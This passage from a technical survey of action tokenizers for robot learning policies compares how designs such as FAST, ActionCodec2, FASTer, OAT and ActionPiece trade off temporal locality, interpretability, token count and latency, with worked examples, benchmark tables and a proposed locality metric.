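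| Timestep | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spline weight | 0 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Cosine coefficient | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.010 | −0.010 | −0.031 | −0.050 | −0.094 |

Changing the spline weight leaves nine of the 16 timesteps unchanged, while changing the cosine coefficient alters all of them. If each token stores one weight for one joint, changing a token also leaves the other joints' trajectories unchanged.

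Stronger compression makes spline tokens less local, though, because allowing fewer weights widens the bumps. A cubic spline that divides the chunk into L intervals needs L + 3 weights per joint, and each bump spans four intervals. The example has eight intervals and 11 weights, a modest saving on 16 values. To describe 50 timesteps with only eight weights, the spline would have five intervals of ten timesteps each, and a bump in the middle would cover 40 timesteps.

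### Releasing each action as it is ready

ActionCodec2 ties its tokens to individual timesteps more closely. Dong and colleagues designed it as a streaming tokenizer, so the robot can execute an action as soon as the tokens for its timestep are complete, while the policy generates the rest of the chunk.

Its vocabulary starts from primitives, which are fixed small motions such as 10 mm along one axis. At each timestep the encoder picks one primitive for each coordinate. It also keeps track of the position the decoder will have reached so far, and picks the primitive that brings the decoded position closest to the demonstrated one. Here is what this does for three motions of 3.4 mm each, with primitives spaced 10 mm apart and a tolerance of 5 mm:

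| Motion | Error if rounded alone | Distance to make up | Primitive chosen | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 mm | 3.4 mm | 3.4 mm | 0 | 3.4 mm |
| 3.4 mm | 6.8 mm | 6.8 mm | 10 mm | −3.2 mm |
| 3.4 mm | 10.2 mm | 0.2 mm | 0 | 0.2 mm |

If the encoder rounded each motion separately, it would output 0 every time and the decoded hand would never move. With the correction, the error never exceeds 5 mm.

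A short calculation gives the number of primitives this takes. Let ε be the tolerance and b the furthest the hand can move along an axis in one timestep, in either direction. Before the correction, the error can lie anywhere from −(b + ε) to b + ε. Each primitive can handle a stretch of length 2ε, so covering the whole range takes

N = ⌈(2b + 2ε) / 2ε⌉ = ⌈1 + b/ε⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An arm that moves at up to 1.2 metres per second and receives 15 commands per second can move 80 mm per timestep, which gives 17 primitives per axis at a tolerance of 5 mm. Binning absolute positions in a 4-metre workspace to the same accuracy would take 400 bins. Dong and colleagues prove that no decoder reading one symbol per timestep can guarantee the tolerance with fewer symbols, even if the encoder knows the whole movement in advance. Rotations follow the same scheme, with somewhat more primitives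 than the minimum.

In reported measurements on 20-timestep chunks, the position error exceeded 5 mm in 48.3% of cases with FAST, 87.9% with OAT and none with ActionCodec2.

One primitive per coordinate at every timestep would still make a long sequence, so ActionCodec2 merges primitives that often occur together. Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges only neighbours in a fixed order. Dong and colleagues' version, Set-BPE, can merge any primitives within a timestep regardless of order, such as a small upward motion and a small rotation about the vertical axis. It then merges across nearby timesteps, for example when a steady motion repeats the same token. On held-out data, Set-BPE used 6.6% to 10.7% fewer tokens than ordinary byte-pair encoding.

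These merged tokens are easier to interpret than FAST's. The joint a FAST token applies to depends on how many integers come before it, whereas each ActionCodec2 vocabulary entry lists the coordinates it sets. The earlier tokens determine only the timestep, because a new token always starts at the earliest timestep that still has an empty coordinate. A value meant for the gripper therefore can't end up on the wrist because of a mistake early in the string. During generation, a mask rules out tokens that would overlap values already set, and Dong and colleagues observed no malformed output in 12,510 evaluation episodes.

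After merging, it is only roughly true that each action has its own tokens. In the version for end-effector control (commands for the hand's position and rotation) that Dong and colleagues fitted to many robots, 53.4% of timesteps needed no new token because earlier tokens had already filled them. On the data used for fitting, 74.6% of tokens covered a single timestep and 3.4% covered four or more. On held-out data, the shares were 59.9% and 14.7%. It is still possible to confine every token to one timestep, and Dong and colleagues did so for some experiments so that they could give the policy the robot's measured state after every action.

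Whether a token's effect stays at one timestep also depends on whether one measures displacement or position. The primitives are displacements, so replacing a primitive of 0 with one of 10 mm at the fifth of 20 timesteps changes only that displacement, but it shifts the hand's position by 10 mm from then on. The second-order variants of ActionCodec2, which have the best simulation scores, store changes in velocity instead. In these variants, a swap that adds 2 mm per timestep at the fifth timestep changes all 16 displacements from that timestep on and moves the end point by 32 mm, unless the decoder reaches a speed limit.

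The error correction also makes tokens harder to interpret. The three motions in the table are identical, yet the encoder gave them the primitives 0, 10 and 0. The second motion got a 10 mm primitive because of leftover rounding error, not because the demonstrator sped up. An attribution to that token would explain partly the motion and partly the rounding error.

### Patches that the network mixes again

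Before encoding, *FASTer* cuts the chunk into patches, each covering a stretch of time and a group of related dimensions, such as the hand's position, its orientation or the gripper. This division looks well suited to interpretation. Its purpose is to separate quantities with very different distributions, since a gripper is usually either open or closed while a hand position varies continuously.

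The encoder then compresses the patches into a grid with C_h positions for time and C_a for the action dimensions. Residual vector quantization gives each grid position three codes, one per level. For LIBERO, a chunk of 20 timesteps and 7 dimensions has C_h = 1 and C_a = 7, which makes 1 × 7 × 3 = 21 tokens. With only one position for time, no token can belong to an early or late part of the chunk. The same is true for every single-arm robot in the paper. On the two-arm robots, C_h is 2 for 32 timesteps, so the tokens could at best separate the first half of the chunk from the second.

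Tokens may not even stay separated by joint. *FASTer* describes its encoder and decoder as a hybrid of convolutions and a transformer with a global receptive field, so any position can depend on any other. A code in the gripper's position could therefore also move the wrist. The training loss doesn't prevent this, and the paper doesn't test what happens when a single code changes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the codes are fairly independent. The policy can predict all seven codes of one level at once, without conditioning any on the values chosen for the others. In an ablation on LIBERO, this raised success from 95.5% to 96.7% and cut the delay from 323 to 140 milliseconds. But this result concerns how the policy predicts the codes, not which joints they move. Two codes could be independent in the demonstrations and still move the same joint. Swapping one code at a time and measuring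 which joints move would show whether each code is tied to one joint.

The tokens do have a coarse-to-fine order, because the policy generates all the codes of one residual level before starting on the next.

### Tokens with a rank but no place in time

Residual codes get their order from the way the tokenizer computes them, whereas OAT trains for an order directly. Its encoder is a transformer that receives the action chunk together with eight registers, extra positions that gather information from every timestep. Finite scalar quantization rounds each register to one of 1,000 codes. OAT then uses nested dropout to train the order. At each training step, it keeps the first K codes, with K drawn at random, and replaces the rest with a learned mask vector. The decoder still has to reconstruct the whole chunk.

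Liu and colleagues show why this moves the most useful information forward. Let ε(0) be the average error when the mask replaces every code, and let Δ_i be the amount by which code i reduces it. The expected training error is then

ε(0) − Σ P(K ≥ i) · Δ_i, over all codes i

In their version, K is 1, 2, 4 or 8 with equal probability. The procedure always keeps the first code, keeps the second three-quarters of the time, the third and fourth half the time, and the last four a quarter of the time. A given reduction in error therefore counts four times as much at the first code as at the eighth.

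Because training covers short prefixes, a policy can stop early and still get a complete movement. *OAT* measured success after decoding different numbers of codes, and also trained a tokenizer without nested dropout. All four benchmarks, including MetaWorld, RoboCasa and the ten long LIBERO tasks, use simulated manipulation tasks.

| Codes decoded | LIBERO | Robomimic | MetaWorld | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
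| 1 | 11.7% | 50.8% | 11.3% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 39.8% | 52.5% | 16.4% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 65.3% | 19.5% | 51.7% |
| 8 | 56.3% | 73.1% | 24.4% | 54.6% |
| 8, without nested dropout | 35.2% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 48.5% |

The first code alone achieves 87% of the full score on RoboCasa but only 21% on the long LIBERO tasks. On a real arm, success at placing a ball rose from 7 of 20 trials with one code to 16 of 20 with eight. With short prefixes, the arm often came close to the goal but failed at the last precise step.

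Eight codes trained without nested dropout did worse on LIBERO than two ordered ones. This is good evidence that the training method helps, but less clear evidence that the order itself does. Nested dropout also trains the decoder to work with incomplete information, which could make it less sensitive to a policy's mistakes in the later codes.

An OAT code isn't tied to a particular timestep. Each register draws on all timesteps, and each decoded timestep draws on all the codes, so any code can change any value in the chunk. The order of the codes also reflects squared error, which is not the same as importance to the task. Leaving out a brief correction just before a grasp adds little to the error over 32 timesteps, so the correction could easily end up in a late code.

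The ordering makes it simpler to attribute parts of a command to particular codes. One can decode the first code alone, then the first two, and so on, and record how the command changes at each step. Suppose a joint's last command is 0.40 with one code, 0.52 with two, 0.55 with four and 0.56 with all eight. The contributions are 0.40, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up exactly to the final command even though the decoder is nonlinear. The learned mask provides a neutral baseline, which most action decoders lack. But this method can only remove codes from the end of the string, because training never hides an early code while keeping a later one.

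### Similar movements and similar codes

ActionPiece aims to preserve how close movements are to each other. Lian and colleagues point out that small reconstruction errors can distort the differences between movements. If two demonstrations move the hand 10 mm and 11 mm, and the tokenizer reproduces them as 10.8 mm and 10.2 mm, each error is below 1 mm but the longer movement has become the shorter one. A policy that predicts every token correctly will still execute the distorted movements.

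Their measure of this, physical rank consistency (PRC), uses a distance between chunks that combines differences in hand position, rotation and gripper state. For each chunk, it finds the 32 nearest others and computes the rank correlation between their distances from that chunk before and after tokenization. For example, if three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 are at 1.1, 1.0 and 3.2 after decoding, the closest two have swapped places and the correlation is 0.5. PRC is the average correlation over all chunks, and a value of 1 means that the tokenizer preserved the order of every chunk's neighbours by distance.

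PRC compares decoded movements, so it doesn't test whether similar movements share codes. Fine binning should score close to 1, because it barely changes the movements, yet a policy receives its tokens as unrelated labels. The nearness of ActionPiece's codes comes from two additions to its training loss. For each chunk in a training batch, the procedure picks a near neighbour and a far one by physical distance. The first addition is

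softplus(D_near − D_far + 0.1), where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

and D is the distance between the learned representations. If D_near is 0.3 and D_far is 0.9, the loss is 0.47. If the two are the wrong way round, it is 1.10. The second addition applies the same formula to the probabilities with which the tokenizer would assign each chunk to the entries of its codebook, so that similar movements tend to get the same codes.

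ActionPiece scored highest on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus in the comparison described under FAST, which used the same policy network for every tokenizer. It also reached 71.9% on SimplerEnv and 51.5% on VLA-Arena, a simulated benchmark with tasks of increasing difficulty. In Lian and colleagues' ablations, the two additions together improved both PRC and success. CAP and ProAct instead pursue nearness in the policy's output and in the decoder. None of these methods ties a code to a particular moment.

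*ActionCodec* addresses the related question of whether codes persist when the chunk moves forward by one timestep. The old and new chunks share most of their movement, so someone tracking a code such as "close the gripper" through an episode would want most of the codes to stay the same too.

FAST tokens usually change when the chunk moves forward by one timestep. If the joint in the running example keeps rising and the gripper stays closed, the shifted chunk has joint commands [0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8] and gripper commands [−1, 1, 1, 1]. The row of integers changes from [6, 0, −4, −18, 0, 0, 0, 8] to [10, 10, −4, −13, 0, −10, 0, −5], and none of the tokens A, B and C can appear in the new string. Under binning, six of the eight tokens would reappear, shifted by one timestep.

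Ordinary residual codes can be just as unstable, which is why *ActionCodec* trains a single stable codebook before adding residual levels. Even ActionCodec2's local tokens can change depending on where encoding starts. If it starts at the second of the three 3.4 mm motions, with no error carried over, the primitives for the last two motions become 0 and 10 instead of 10 and 0.

### Token counts and delay

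*OAT* provides the most direct comparison of costs. All its policies used the same small transformer, with about 5 million parameters, and predicted 32 timesteps of 7 dimensions on an A100:

| Tokenizer | Tokens per chunk | Time per chunk | Success on long LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 224 | 517.2 ms | 14.4% |
| FAST | 44.2 on average | 114.4 ms | 23.0% |
| QueST | 8 | 27.1 ms | 48.2% |
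| OAT, eight codes | 8 | 27.4 ms | 56.3% |
| OAT, one code | 1 | 10.5 ms | 11.7% |

The time grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens, by a little over 2 milliseconds per token. FAST's success rate probably understates what it can do, because this comparison rejected every string that didn't decode. On the other three benchmarks in the paper, FAST did worse than binning.

Larger policies show the same pattern with longer delays. *FASTer* reports that, on a consumer graphics card, its own model took 112 milliseconds per LIBERO chunk and π0-FAST took 197 to 556. For a whole-body robot with 21 dimensions, its model took 237 milliseconds and π0-FAST took 1.1 to 3 seconds.

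Among these tokenizers, only binning ties each token to a moment, and it is by far the slowest. ActionCodec2 shows that tying tokens to moments doesn't have to be slow. At 15 timesteps per second, it averaged 8.8 tokens per second on the data used for fitting, compared with the 105 binning would need. Part of the reduction comes from its looser tolerance of 5 mm, whereas FAST reproduces individual commands to within 1 mm. With a tolerance of 1 mm, ActionCodec2 needed 20.7 tokens per second, still about a fifth of binning's count. The rate also depends on the data. In a test on unseen episodes, 20 timesteps took about 30 tokens.

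Dong and colleagues also ask how many bits a tokenizer could save in principle by encoding a whole chunk together. In their example with 17 primitives, a single timestep takes log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits per axis, and encoding the chunk together can save at most 0.09 of those bits. This limit favors local tokens, but it applies only to tokenizers that guarantee the tolerance for every movement the arm could make. A tokenizer without that guarantee can save more because real demonstrations are smooth and repetitive. Dong and colleagues expect chunk tokenizers to compress very dynamic motion better than local ones.

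### Does locality cost performance?

The evidence so far suggests that it need not, although no experiment isolates locality properly. Dong and colleagues trained the same VLA with each tokenizer. The ActionCodec2 row is the first-order version fitted to each benchmark, whose tokens set displacements:

| Tokenizer | Does one token act on a limited span? | LIBERO | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionCodec2 | yes | 96.9% | 90.8% |
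| BEAST | yes | 95.5% | 86.5% |
| OAT | no | 96.4% | 19.0% |
| ActionCodec | no | 95.1% | 64.4% |
| FAST | no | 92.8% | 86.0% |

ActionCodec2 scores highest in the table on both benchmarks. BEAST comes second on SimplerEnv, just ahead of FAST, but is about a point behind OAT on LIBERO. ActionCodec2's half-point lead over OAT on LIBERO is small enough to be chance. The tokenizers also differ in much more than locality. For example, replacing Set-BPE with ordinary merging lowered ActionCodec2's LIBERO score by 2.6 points, even though the primitives stayed the same.

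In other experiments, tokens that affect more of the trajectory worked better. The second-order version of ActionCodec2, in which one token changes all later displacements, beat the first-order version on every benchmark. For the tokenizers fitted to many robots, the gain was 1.5 points on LIBERO, 1.9 on SimplerEnv and 4.7 on LIBERO-Plus. QueST also did worse with a mirrored convolutional decoder than with full attention, especially on new tasks with few demonstrations.

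Releasing actions in order is a clear advantage when the robot can't wait. In Dong and colleagues' LIBERO test with a running clock, one ActionCodec2 policy succeeded in 91.0% of episodes when it released each action immediately and in 73.1% when it held the actions back until the chunk was complete. The median wait for the first action was 124 milliseconds with immediate release and about a second when actions were held back. Both conditions used the same trained policy, so the comparison isolates the effect of release order well.

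Local tokens also let the policy react within a chunk. Dong and colleagues randomly varied object weights, friction and damping, and compared a policy that received the robot's state only at the start of each chunk with one that received it after every action. Success rose from 64.7% to 79.0% with the more frequent updates. When objects moved around the table, successful grasps rose from 27.6% to 46.2%, though in that test the more frequently updated policy also received the objects' positions. Such a policy also helps with attribution, because one can examine how a particular token depended on what the robot had measured just before it.

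A cleaner test of locality would keep ActionCodec2's primitives fixed and vary only the maximum number of timesteps a merged token can span, starting at one. Any change in success would then come from merging across time, although the number of tokens would also change.

Nearly all these comparisons judge tokenizers by whether the robot completed its task, and none tests whether a person or a program could predict what a token does. The closest to a test of readability is an experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which general-purpose AI models controlled a simulated robot by writing ActionCodec2 tokens directly. The models could save useful sequences as macros and give them names, such as "grasp_from_row_hover", and descriptions. In a task that required finding the right order of three blocks, GPT-6 Astra's decisions per attempt fell from 17.0 to 8.3 over four rounds as its macro library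 grew. It made about 45 decisions per attempt when it had to specify hand positions instead.

The models evidently learned what the tokens did well enough to plan with them. But the experiment didn't include FAST or learned codes, so it doesn't show that locality is why they could. Claude Opus 5.5 later used the same library to complete a new task in 16 decisions. It had failed after 63 decisions without the library, but there was only one episode in each condition.

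### Comparing the designs and measuring locality

The table compares the main designs, including VQActFlow, the learned tokenizer with a convolutional decoder. For most learned tokenizers, nobody has measured the effect of single tokens, so the entries are inferred from the architecture and the training loss.

| Tokenizer | Temporal locality | Separation of joints | Coarse-to-fine order | Nearness | Total decodability |
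|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | one timestep | yes | no | between neighbouring bins | yes, at fixed length |
| FAST | no | often several joints | mostly | no | no |
| BEAST | limited span | yes, with one weight per token | no, ordered by time | between neighbouring weights | yes, with a fixed number of weights |
| VQActFlow | limited span | no | no | not trained for | yes |
| FASTer | no, on single-arm robots | possible but untested | by residual level | not trained for | yes |
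| OAT | no | no | trained for | not trained for | yes |
| ActionPiece | no | no | by residual level | trained for | yes |
| ActionCodec | no | no | by residual level | aims for persistent codes | yes |
| ActionCodec2, first-order | one or a few timesteps | token lists its coordinates | no, ordered by time | weakened by error correction | yes, with a mask |

A single number would make the first column more precise. Suppose one replaces token i, keeps the other tokens and decodes the string again. Let Δ(t, d) be the resulting change in joint d at timestep t, in normalized units. The locality of the token for a window of w timesteps is then

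locality(w) = largest share of Σ Δ(t, d)² that falls within any w neighbouring timesteps

with the sum running over all joints and timesteps. For a chunk of 16 timesteps, the curves discussed above give these values:

| What the token changes | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One bin | 100% | 100% |
| One cubic spline weight | 94% | 99.9% |
| Slowest cosine wave | 34% | 46% |
| Constant wave | 19% | 31% |

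The constant wave gives the lowest possible score, 19%, because it spreads its effect evenly and the score counts only three of the 16 timesteps. For a learned tokenizer, one would average the score over many strings and many replacement codes, leaving out swaps that hardly change the movement because their shares would be mostly noise. If the design assigns a code to particular timesteps, as VQActFlow does, fixing the window at those timesteps in advance is a stricter test than searching for the best window.

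The score also needs a stated unit, because the same token can score differently in displacements and in positions. A first-order ActionCodec2 token that acts on one timestep scores 100% in displacements. In positions, swapping the token at the fifth of 20 timesteps shifts timesteps 5 through 20 equally, so a window of three contains only 19% of the change. The matching score for the separation of joints adds up the changes over time instead and takes the share that falls on a single joint.
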